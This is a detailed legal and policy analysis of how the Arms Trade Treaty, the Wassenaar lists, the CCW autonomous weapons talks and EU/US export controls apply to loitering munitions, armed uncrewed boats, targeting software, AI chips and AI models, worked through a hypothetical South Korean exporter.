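# The Arms Trade Treaty, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the UN autonomous weapons talks as ways to govern transfers of military AI

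## The three forums, their members and how they decide

Three international forums bear on the export of autonomous weapons and of the software and chips behind them. The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), adopted in 2013 and in force since December 2014, sets binding rules for the international trade in conventional arms. Under the non-binding Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states agree on common export control lists and apply them through national law. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN convention with 128 parties, has protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the CCW has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017, and the UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on them since 2023.

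If a South Korean company applies for a licence to export an armed drone that searches an area and picks its own targets, officials in Seoul start from a control list, which sets out the items that may not leave the country without a government licence. South Korea bases its list on the ones that the Wassenaar states agree. The ATT then requires the officials to consider what the buyer is likely to do with the drone and, in some cases, to refuse the licence. The CCW talks instead concern whether armed forces may use such a drone at all and how much control a human must keep over it. The CCW has no rule specific to these weapons yet, so on those questions the officials have only international humanitarian law (IHL), the general law governing conduct in armed conflict, which includes the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

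The sale is a transfer, a term that under the ATT covers export, import, transit, trans-shipment and brokering. The drone is a weapon, but its camera, processor and navigation software may be dual-use items, meaning civilian goods, software or technology with possible military uses. Exporters in the European Union need authorisation for the dual-use items on the EU's list (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, 2026). In the CCW talks, the drone would count as a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

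### Legal force and decision rules

The ATT binds its parties under international law. It had 118 parties in August 2026, according to an EU statement from the treaty's annual conference, reported in The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade* (2026). The parties try to decide by consensus, which means that no participating state objects, but they can vote if consensus fails. At the annual conference, matters of substance then need a two-thirds majority. Amendments need a three-quarters majority of the parties present and voting, and bind only the states that accept them. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the treaty's text in March 2013, and the General Assembly adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3.

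Wassenaar is not based on a treaty. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the US nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes it as a voluntary association with no formal mechanism to enforce compliance. Its members set it up in 1995 and 1996 to replace COCOM, a Cold War committee of 17 states that had restricted exports to communist countries. They gave it the broader purpose of preventing "destabilising accumulations" of arms anywhere by making transfers more transparent and governments more careful. To join, a state must produce or export arms or related dual-use goods and run effective export controls. The members meet in plenary in Vienna, usually each December, and decide by consensus.

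A Wassenaar entry gets its legal force from national law. Once the members agree to list an item, each government adds the entry to its own regulations, and a company that ships the item without a licence then breaks domestic law. Each government still decides whether to grant the licence. In the case of the South Korean drone, Wassenaar membership helps explain why the company has to apply for a licence, but Seoul remains free to approve the application.

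The CCW is also binding, but most of its rules are in five protocols that states accept separately, on subjects such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The 1995 laser protocol bans states from transferring the weapons as well as using them, so a protocol on LAWS could in principle restrict exports directly. The parties decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as the Associated Press noted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

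The General Assembly follows different rules when it adopts resolutions on autonomous weapons. Every UN member has one vote, no state has a veto, and a majority is enough to pass a text. Resolutions can convene consultations among all UN members, including states that never joined the CCW, or call on the CCW parties to act. But they are not legally binding, so they cannot oblige South Korea, for example, to refuse an export licence.

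### Who belongs to what

The table shows nine states that produce, export or use military drones on a significant scale, or that matter to the supply of chips. The Wassenaar column follows the membership list in the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*. The ATT and CCW columns show each state's status as of 2025, so they omit any later ratifications.

| State | Arms Trade Treaty | Wassenaar Arrangement | CCW |
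|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed, not ratified | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | No | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes |
| India | No | Yes | Yes |
| Israel | Signed, not ratified | No | Yes |
| Turkey | Signed, not ratified | Yes | Yes |
| Iran | No | No | No |
| Ukraine | Signed, not ratified | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes |

South Korea is the only one of the nine countries in all three forums, and Iran is in none. If the company in the example were Turkish, officials in Ankara would work from the Wassenaar lists but would not have to carry out the ATT's risk assessment. If it were Chinese, officials in Beijing would have to carry out the assessment but would not work from the lists. The US signature on the ATT means little, because the first Trump administration told the UN in 2019 that the United States did not intend to become a party.

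Of the three forums, the ATT has the firmest obligations but the weakest coverage of the states in the table. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter on 2025 from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that the number of parties keeps rising slowly, but key suppliers and recipients stay out and many parties fail to file required reports. The treaty still covers a large part of the trade. All EU members belong to it, and by the EU's own figures they account for about a quarter of global arms exports. During 2025 the parties argued over transfers to Israel and over arms reaching the warring sides in Sudan. They also agreed to draw up a five-year strategy for the treaty by 2027, which SIPRI counts among their efforts to reinvigorate the ATT process.

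### Wassenaar under a Russian veto

The Wassenaar Arrangement has the opposite problem because most of the large arms and technology exporters are members, including Russia. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the other members have been trying to restrict exports of sensitive technology to a fellow member. SIPRI reports that Russia used its veto to keep several proposed additions off the control lists. In response, the EU and a growing number of states adopted their own controls on items that the members had discussed.

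NTI's profile seems to contradict this, since it says the absence of a veto over list revisions is one difference between Wassenaar and COCOM. SIPRI's account fits recent events better. According to NTI's own chronology, members noted at the December 2024 plenary that some of them had introduced national controls on quantum computing after failing to find consensus. NTI's remark does reflect members' national discretion. Russia can keep an item off the common list, but it cannot stop Japan or the Netherlands from requiring a licence for that item at home.

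Wassenaar members still update the control lists. They added controls on supersonic flight technology and submarine propulsion at the 2022 plenary, and updated those on intrusion software and network surveillance systems at the 2024 plenary. At the 29th plenary, on 3 and 4 December 2025, they revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also deleted entries on certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. Imaging sensors are important for drones that find their own targets, but the chair's summary mentions neither AI nor advanced chips. Russia appears to allow technical updates while blocking at least some of the additions that other members want most. This is a problem for a fast-moving technology, where new entries matter more than revisions to old ones.

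South Korea chairs the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2026, the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary year. The next plenary is in December, and no outcome had appeared in the news by 5 December.

### The CCW talks in 2026

In the CCW the same consensus rule applies to a harder task, because the parties have no existing text on LAWS to maintain. The GGE spent 2024 to 2026 trying to write one. Its mandate was to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to an official record from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2025). The Dutch representative to the Conference on Disarmament called this "a carefully crafted formula" (Netherlands and You, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). An important part of the formula was the condition "without prejudging its nature", which let states work on the same draft whether or not they wanted a treaty.

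The group finished on time, adopting its report by consensus on 4 September 2026 after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report's elements include a characterisation of LAWS, a requirement of human judgement and control, and measures on risk and accountability. The group recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse these elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The parties hold a review conference every five years to take stock of the convention.

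At a preparatory meeting the following week, governments gave very different views of the report they had agreed to, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the result monumental. Austria's delegate said that it fell well below expectations, because a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had been removed. Austria wanted the elements to become the basis for negotiating a protocol, and argued that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing. Russia welcomed the report and called the CCW the best possible platform. It also said that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that each state should decide what form human control takes. The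 United Kingdom and China both praised the consensus and asked for a next mandate that could also win consensus.

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda that day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had also pushed the November 2024 meeting into informal mode by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure unless the other delegates restricted observers, according to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024). In 2026 delegates again continued informally, and observers, including the European Union, were excluded.

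Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that the conference launch treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened to their proposal. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The decisive meetings were closed, so the details of who objected to which word are partly second-hand, but the main events match the news agencies' reports.

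Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states would have accepted a deadline of one year. By Thursday evening all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Some delegations wanted "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol". On Friday afternoon the term "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, and few in the room seemed to know what it meant. The majority then made a series of concessions. It accepted first a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption that it would be a protocol, and finally the same instrument without that presumption. At about two on Saturday morning the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected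 to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases were gone an hour and a half later.

The decision that remained was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Drawing on reporting by Politico and NPR, Stanciuc (2026) adds in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the work will proceed under international humanitarian law, that a group of government experts will report back in 2028, and that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument.

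Russia was the most obstructive state, but it was not the only one. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. According to a Brazilian diplomat, the states that had pushed for a treaty softened their position in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

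Accounts of the result differ. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, presented it as a move backed by around 100 nations, while the Associated Press said that the effort to set firm rules had stalled. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, spoke of a "significant achievement" and also of a glass half full or half empty.

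The new mandate goes a step further than the old one, since the experts' task is now to elaborate an instrument rather than to formulate elements of one. The word "elaborate" does little by itself to determine whether the result will be a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a treaty. But in that case states had named a convention as the goal. In the new mandate they named an "instrument", which could turn out to be a protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines, and they kept the consensus rule for choosing between them. Russia or the United States can therefore hold out for guidelines until 2028 without any procedural penalty.

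### Votes in the General Assembly

No state has such a veto in the First Committee in New York, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, in which all UN members sit. Each autumn since 2023, the committee has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by a very large majority. In 2023 the vote was 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions; Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. In 2024 it was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions; Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against.

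In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty. The United States, which had voted in favour in the two previous years, joined Russia in voting against. This switch matters more than the small drop in votes in favour because it means two of the largest arms exporters have opposed even a non-binding text.

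The resolution's text was mild. Austria and 30 co-sponsors asked the CCW parties to complete the GGE's elements "with a view to future negotiation", and the campaign complained that the resolution neither launched negotiations nor provided for another round of the consultations that 96 states had attended in May 2025. Many governments that vote yes in New York are endorsing the CCW process, not promising to negotiate a treaty outside it. South Korea and the United Kingdom, for instance, voted for the 2023 resolution but were among the states that reportedly resisted binding rules in Geneva in 2026. This limits what can be inferred from the 2026 vote, in which support rose again, to 163 states (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

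## Which weapons, software and chips each forum covers

The three forums define what they cover in different ways, so a product can be covered by one but not another. The ATT names types of weapon, such as tanks and warships. The Wassenaar lists give detailed technical specifications, such as a computer's processing speed. The CCW group has described a function: the ability to choose and attack a target without an operator's help.

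Suppose that the South Korean company from the earlier example wants to sell four things abroad:

- a loitering munition, meaning a drone that waits over an area and then dives onto a target, with software on board that selects the target
- an uncrewed boat about ten metres long, armed with a machine gun
- target-recognition software, sent as an update to drones that the customer already owns
- general-purpose AI chips, or an AI model, with which a foreign army will recommend targets to its human commanders.

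### The ATT's eight categories

Article 2(1) of the ATT covers battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. The negotiators took the first seven categories from the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary reporting scheme dating from 1991. Each party writes its own definitions, but under Article 5(3) its definitions of those seven categories may not cover less than the Register's descriptions did when the treaty entered into force in December 2014.

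Later changes to the Register therefore do not raise the minimum. In 2016, for example, the Register's combat aircraft category began to mention uncrewed combat aircraft explicitly, but ATT parties are free to ignore that change. Ignoring it makes little practical difference, because the 2014 description already covered fixed-wing aircraft "designed, equipped or modified" to engage targets and did not mention a pilot.

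The descriptions of weapons covered by the Arms Trade Treaty are based on features such as weight, calibre, range and armament. None of them depends on who or what picks the target, so adding autonomy to a weapon does not change whether the treaty covers it.

The relevant category for the loitering munition is missiles, which has a minimum range of 25 kilometres and includes remotely piloted vehicles that have the characteristics of missiles. It covers a munition that flies 40 kilometres, whether an operator or the munition's own software selects the target. A backpack-sized munition that flies 10 kilometres is below the minimum range. A government could still treat it as a light weapon, but the treaty does not clearly require that.

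The ten-metre boat with a machine gun falls far below the warship category, which starts at 500 tonnes and includes smaller vessels only if they can launch missiles or torpedoes with a range of at least 25 kilometres. The gun may count as a light weapon, in which case officials in Seoul would have to assess the export of the gun but not of the boat that aims it.

Article 3 of the Arms Trade Treaty extends its export rules to ammunition that the listed weapons fire, launch or deliver, which would include a short-range loitering munition designed for launch from a combat aircraft. Article 4 extends them to parts and components, but only if the export is "in a form that provides the capability to assemble" a listed weapon.

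Whether software can be a part in this sense is unsettled. Article 4 does not limit parts to physical objects, and a modern armed drone cannot fly or aim without its code. If a company shipped all the hardware for a drone and sent the flight and targeting software separately, it would be odd to treat the software as irrelevant to assembly. But the update in the example is for drones that are already complete, so it does not give the customer the capability to assemble them. The drafting history also suggests a narrow reading, because a chair's draft from 2011 listed technology alongside parts and components and the final treaty does not. The update is therefore probably outside the ATT, although Article 5(3) encourages parties to apply the treaty to the broadest range of arms and any party could choose to include it.

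Article 4 of the Arms Trade Treaty obliges all parties to regulate parts and components, but Control Arms (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counts only 53 that do, fewer than half. Most of these are EU or Wassenaar members.

### The 2026 debate on the ATT's scope

The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) records that the parties discussed these gaps in the working group in March 2026. The United Kingdom briefed the group on the latest review of the UN Register, in which it had taken part. The Register's experts had reaffirmed that both crewed and uncrewed systems count if they meet a category's definition. They had also found that the warship thresholds are poorly suited to smaller and uncrewed vessels with advanced capabilities and currently leave them out. These findings do not bind the ATT parties, but the same reasoning applies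 to the treaty because it borrowed the Register's categories. At the same meeting, the Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva, also described uncrewed maritime systems as outside the treaty.

The Control Arms coalition warned in *ATT Scope* (2026), a statement to the working group, that autonomous weapons, some uncrewed systems and directed-energy weapons may remain outside the treaty, depending on how each state interprets it. The warning is right about weapons that fit none of the eight descriptions, such as the boat, but too pessimistic about an autonomous tank or a long-range loitering munition, which a party could exclude only by going below the minimum in Article 5(3).

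Some delegations raised AI and the blurring line between civilian and military technology. Others cautioned against dwelling on new technology when small arms, parts and components are still the priority for many states. Their concern is understandable, since some parties have no comprehensive control list. El Salvador, Côte d'Ivoire and Togo told the meeting that they were still compiling theirs. On dual-use technology, the chair concluded that "the ATT applies to conventional arms". General-purpose chips and AI models are not conventional arms, so on this view the treaty does not cover them, even when an army buys them.

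One proposal would have created an informal technical group to review national control lists and make recommendations. Several delegations supported it, while others worried about duplication and an already crowded agenda. The August 2026 conference put off the decision. According to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026), the parties asked the working group to keep discussing scope and control lists, and to consider whether an informal group would be useful, "taking into account existing multilateral regimes and their control lists". They did not change what the treaty covers. Control Arms had complained beforehand that recommending more dialogue without deciding on next steps would leave the agenda broader but without direction.

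### The Wassenaar lists

Wassenaar, the best known of those existing regimes, has two lists. The munitions list covers military items in 22 numbered entries, ML1 to ML22, and the dual-use list has nine technical categories. Both are far more detailed than the ATT and cover software and technology as well as hardware.

The loitering munition falls under ML10, which covers uncrewed aircraft specially designed or modified for military use, including autonomous programmable vehicles. A government could also classify it under ML4, the entry for bombs, rockets and missiles. Neither entry has a minimum range, so the backpack model also needs a licence.

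Category ML9 of the Wassenaar munitions list covers vessels specially designed or modified for military use, regardless of their size or whether they carry weapons. It therefore includes the boat that the ATT does not cover, and the company needs a South Korean licence to export it.

The software update falls under ML21, which covers software specially designed or modified to operate equipment on the munitions list, such as the customer's armed drones. ML21 also covers software that enables unlisted equipment to perform the military functions of listed equipment. The company would therefore still need a licence if the update turned a customer's ordinary commercial quadcopters into weapons that hunt vehicles. ML22 covers the related technology, meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or operate a listed item.

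The chips and the model are harder to place because nobody designed them for military use. Entry 4.A.3 on the dual-use list covers computers above 70 weighted teraflops, a measure based on calculations with numbers at least 64 bits long. AI systems mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and some newer AI chips sacrifice 64-bit speed to do more of these shorter calculations. A large AI server may or may not cross the threshold, which is a poor measure of how useful the server is for AI. Wassenaar has no entry specifically for AI chips, and none for AI models.

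A model could still fall under ML21, which includes software specially designed for military command, control and intelligence. If the company trained a general-purpose model further on an army's surveillance footage and built it into a targeting system, the result would plausibly meet that description. The original model would not meet it, even if it provided most of the system's capability.

The dual-use list does cover some of the hardware used with these products. Entries 6.A.2 and 6.A.3 cover advanced optical sensors and cameras, including the thermal imagers that let a drone find vehicles at night. Entry 9.A.12 covers civilian drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for an hour or more, and some with shorter endurance that can take off in strong winds. A government that wants to slow another country's work on autonomous weapons can therefore refuse a licence for the sensor,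 even if it does not control the software that interprets the images.

### Open-weight models and the public domain

The Wassenaar lists exempt software and technology "in the public domain", meaning that the supplier has made them available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright alone does not count as a restriction. The exemption appears in the general notes to the dual-use list and, for military technology, in ML22. It is meant to spare textbooks, scientific papers and free software from export licensing.

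The exemption matters for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) for anyone to download. Even if the Wassenaar members agreed on an entry for powerful AI models, published weights would normally fall outside it unless the members also changed the exemption. The exemption may not cover models whose licences forbid certain uses or limit redistribution. Governments also differ on whether a company needs an export licence to publish controlled material. Once the weights are on public servers, an army can copy them without having to request an export.

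The same goes for much of the software in the update. Object-recognition programs that can tell a lorry from a bus are freely available, and a competent engineer can retrain one to recognise armoured vehicles. Officials in Seoul can control the company's unpublished military version, which may be more reliable or better suited to the drone, but they cannot keep the underlying method from the customer.

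### EU and US controls beyond the common lists

Since Russia can keep new items off the Wassenaar lists, the most important recent controls on computing have been adopted outside Wassenaar. In September 2025 the European Commission adopted an update to the EU's dual-use list, which took effect in November. The update added quantum computers and the cryogenic equipment that supports them, machines and materials for making and testing semiconductors, advanced computing circuits, high-temperature coatings, equipment for 3D-printing metal, and peptide synthesisers.

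Earlier updates had mostly copied what Wassenaar and similar regimes had agreed, but this one included items on which those regimes had reached no consensus. The Commission argued that EU states had already supported these controls within the regimes, and that a common list was better than the separate national measures that several had begun to adopt. However, the update only partly addresses AI chips. The Commission's summary gives programmable logic devices as its example of advanced computing circuits, and exporters have to check each processor against the technical parameters.

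EU exporters may also need a licence for unlisted goods, for example if their government tells them that the goods are meant to be built into military items in a country under an arms embargo. This catch-all rule could stop a shipment of ordinary processors to a drone factory, but only if the authorities know who the customer is.

The United States has gone further on chips. Its Commerce Department has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and extended the requirement to several dozen other countries a year later. The main entry, 3A090, uses a measure suited to AI, a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The threshold is 4,800, which Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip narrowly exceeds. The rules can also apply to chips made abroad with US technology, so a South Korean company that resells such chips to China may need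 permission from Washington as well as Seoul.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and caps for most other countries. It also created the first US control on model weights, entry 4E091, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations but excluded open-weight models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

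The older chip controls stayed in place. The department also warned exporters that they may need a licence if they know a customer will use chips to train models for military intelligence in countries such as China. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on China and began to consider applications case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

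US export law still reaches AI models after the end of the 2025 rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force the US developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework for government access to top models before release and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Because the department acted against particular models from one company, its decision gives other governments little to copy into their own control lists, unlike a general threshold such as 10^26 operations.

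### The CCW group's characterisation of autonomous weapons

Paragraph 25 of the CCW group's September 2026 report characterises a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together", instead of listing items. The combination must be able to select and engage targets without an operator, and to do so in a way that results in loss of life. The wording was still open four days before the group adopted the report, as UNODA's document list for the session includes separate suggestions from the chair on this paragraph dated 31 August.

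Before the adoption, the chair said he understood the text to classify a system by what it can do, rather than by its primary function or intended purpose, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them. If the personnel planning an attack pick out a particular enemy formation, he said, they have chosen a "specific group of targets" themselves, and the text treats this case separately. He added that a system still counts as a LAWS if they give it only a class of targets, such as any tank in a certain valley, and it decides which objects to strike.

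On this reading, the loitering munition is a LAWS whatever its range. It remains one even if the customer promises that an operator will confirm every strike, as long as it can also work without confirmation. This is convenient for export control officials, who can examine what a weapon can do before export but can only guess how the buyer will use it.

Under the CCW characterisation, the boat is a LAWS if it can select targets and fire its machine gun by itself, but not if a remote operator has to select each target and fire. Unlike the ATT, the characterisation has no tonnage threshold, so it can cover a boat too small for the ATT.

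The software update may turn the customer's drones into LAWS, although it is not itself a weapon. Once the update is installed, the drone and the software together meet the characterisation, but it is less clear whether the software meets it by itself while the company is sending it. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), used the phrase "functionally integrated combination". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari interprets this to mean that a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to operate. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not belong, because the battery can fire without it.

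The final text requires only that the components operate together. The chair told delegations that the meaning was essentially unchanged. Sari doubts this, because in a network of sensors, computers and weapons, the components that contribute to an attack may change from one moment to the next. The text, read literally, could then cover any component capable of contributing. The target-recognition update would probably qualify under either version, since the drone cannot select targets without it. The change in wording matters more for the chips and the model.

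If the model only recommends targets and a commander decides on each attack, a human intervenes and the system is not a LAWS. If the army can also connect the model directly to its drones, then on Sari's literal reading the model might be part of a LAWS because of what it could do, even if the army never connects it. General-purpose chips in a data centre are a still more distant component, and it is hard to believe that the states meant to include them. The characterisation also gives little guidance on a commander who approves every recommendation within seconds, because that concerns the quality of human control, which the report's other elements address.

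Some states have qualified their agreement to paragraph 25. Turkey, a major drone exporter, stated for the record that it considers the paragraph descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. It added that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research and industrial activity or require states to share source code or training data. The chair called the paragraph a working characterisation. The states that must now draw up an instrument can therefore reopen the paragraph. Until they agree on an instrument, a product does not need an export licence merely because it matches paragraph 25.

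### Results for the test items

The table separates the chips from the model because the national controls treat them differently.

| Item | ATT | Wassenaar lists | EU and US controls beyond Wassenaar | CCW characterisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition with onboard target selection | Covered from a range of 25 km; shorter-range models depend on interpretation | Covered (ML4 or ML10) | Not needed for coverage | LAWS |
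| Small armed uncrewed boat | Outside, unless it carries missiles or torpedoes with a range of at least 25 km; the gun may count separately | Covered (ML9) | Not needed for coverage | LAWS if it can select and engage targets by itself |
| Target-recognition update for armed drones | Probably outside | Covered (ML21) | Not needed for coverage | Part of a LAWS once installed; unclear before that |
| General-purpose AI chips | Outside | No specific entry; some large servers covered (4.A.3) | US licence for China and several dozen other countries; EU covers some advanced circuits | Almost certainly outside |
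| AI model that recommends targets to commanders | Outside | No entry for general models; a military version may be covered (ML21) | US dropped its 2025 rule on weights, but acted against two Anthropic models in June 2026 | Outside if a human decides on each attack; disputed if the model can also direct weapons |

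## What a state must check before it approves a transfer

Suppose a government at war with its neighbour wants to buy the South Korean company's loitering munition. The munition has a range of 40 kilometres, long enough for the ATT to cover it, and its software searches for military vehicles in a border region where civilians still live. Officials in Seoul have to decide whether to license the sale.

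### The ATT's three prohibitions

Article 6 of the ATT sets out three cases in which a party may not approve a transfer, whatever the benefits. Article 6(1) bars transfers that would break a binding measure of the UN Security Council, such as an arms embargo. The officials can check that quickly. Article 6(2) bars transfers that would violate another international agreement the party has joined. No agreement bans autonomous weapons as such, so at present the munition's autonomy does not bring it under Article 6(2).

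Article 6(3) is harder to apply. It prohibits a transfer if the exporting state "has knowledge at the time of authorization" that the buyer would use the arms to commit genocide, crimes against humanity, grave breaches of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, attacks directed against civilians or civilian objects, or other war crimes defined in agreements that the exporter has joined.

The treaty does not say how certain the officials must be. Switzerland declared when it ratified the treaty that reliable information giving substantial grounds for belief is enough. A stricter reading would require near certainty, which officials rarely have about a future war crime. If the buyer has spent months attacking markets with similar drones, Seoul would have to refuse on the Swiss reading. If its record is a few disputed strikes, the officials would move on to Article 7.

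Article 6(3), as worded, appears not to cover some of the harm that an autonomous weapon can do. An attack "directed against" civilians normally involves a person who means to hit them, and software that mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier has no such intention. A commander who knows that the munition cannot tell the two apart may still commit a war crime by launching it. But mere carelessness by a buyer would probably not meet the Article 6(3) test, so officials have to consider it under Article 7.

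### The risk assessment and the overriding risk test

Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess any export that Article 6 does not prohibit. The state must consider whether the munitions would contribute to peace and security or undermine them. It must also consider whether someone could use the munitions to commit or facilitate a serious violation of IHL or human rights law, or an offence under the exporter's treaties on terrorism or organised crime. The assessment must account for the risk of gender-based violence and of serious violence against women and children.

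The officials then look for measures that would reduce these risks, such as a joint training programme with the buyer. They decide only afterwards whether an "overriding risk" remains, and if it does, they must refuse the licence. Control Arms got this order wrong in a flowchart it presented in February 2025 for assessing the risk of gender-based violence. A revised version in 2026 moved the decision on overriding risk to after mitigation.

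The treaty does not define "overriding", and the parties read it differently. Switzerland and Liechtenstein declared that they must refuse an export if harm is more likely than not even after mitigation. New Zealand declared that a substantial risk is enough. The word could also mean that a state may weigh the risk of harm against the benefits to peace and security.

Suppose the officials put the chance of a serious violation at 30 per cent after mitigation. They may approve the sale on the Swiss reading, but would probably have to refuse it on New Zealand's. If the test lets them weigh the risk against the benefits of the sale, they could approve it even at 60 per cent, provided they thought the munitions would help the buyer repel an invasion. Officials seldom have figures like these, but the example shows that the decision can depend on how a state interprets one undefined word.

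EU members apply a different threshold. Their legally binding Common Position on arms exports, revised in 2025, requires them to refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the equipment in serious violations of IHL. An EU official told the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation in March 2026 that members judge this risk from the recipient's past conduct, current conditions and foreseeable developments. On its face, the EU threshold for refusal is easier to meet, because a risk can be clear without being likely or outweighing the benefits. A 30 per cent chance of a serious violation would plausibly be a clear risk. South Korea could adopt the same threshold, but the ATT does not require it to.

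### What autonomy adds to the assessment

The ATT does not mention autonomy, so the points in this part are inferences from Article 7 and from documents written for the CCW talks.

With an ordinary artillery shell, the officials mainly have to predict how the buyer will behave, but for the loitering munition they also have to predict how the software will behave in places and weather that its developers may not have tested. A buyer with a good record could still kill civilians if the software performs badly. An accident does not necessarily violate IHL, but using a weapon whose effects the commander cannot anticipate or limit may well do so. The officials therefore need test results from conditions like those in the border region, as well as reports on the buyer's past conduct.

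The risk also depends on what the munition is allowed to attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes between objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and civilian objects that armed forces use temporarily. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service. A munition that strikes the bus after that hits a protected object. The ICRC also finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of IHL violations. Seoul could therefore approve only a version limited to attacking tanks and radars, and count that limit as mitigation, though it would be worth less if the buyer could remove it by changing a file.

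The officials also need to know how the buyer's forces would control the munition. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 calls for a responsible chain of command, operator training and realistic testing. It also calls for limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and for steps against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Under Article 8 of the ATT, an exporting party can ask an importing party for such information. If the buyer has never trained its operators to cancel an attack, for example, Seoul could make that training a condition of the licence.

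Checking that the buyer keeps its promises is much harder. Chile told the March 2026 meeting that its controls after shipment are limited and that it relies on diplomatic contacts and the end user's assurances. A government at war is unlikely to let foreign officials inspect its strike records. Limits that the manufacturer builds into an autonomous weapon may therefore be more dependable than promises about its use.

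### New information and software updates after delivery

Under Article 7(7), an exporting state that learns of new relevant information after granting a licence is "encouraged to reassess" the authorisation, after consulting the importing state if appropriate. The paragraph does not oblige the state to suspend or revoke the licence. Some parties do so under national law, and several described their procedures to the working group in March.

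Control Arms argued during the 2026 meetings that a party's obligations continue after it grants a licence, and that open-ended licences are inconsistent with Article 7(7). The working group made no recommendation on this. Article 7(7) says states are "encouraged" to reassess, which counts against a strict duty to do so. Control Arms has a stronger practical argument, because a licence with no end date gives officials no regular occasion to reassess the buyer.

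Software updates make this gap more serious. A year after delivery, the company could send an update that adds pickup trucks to the list of targets, even though civilians in the region also drive them. The munition would then carry a risk that nobody assessed when Seoul approved the sale. The update is probably outside the ATT, so the treaty would not clearly require a new assessment. South Korea's Wassenaar-based control list does cover the update, so the company would need another licence to send it unless the first one allowed updates. Seoul could ensure that changes to the targeting functions need a new licence by excluding them from the first one.

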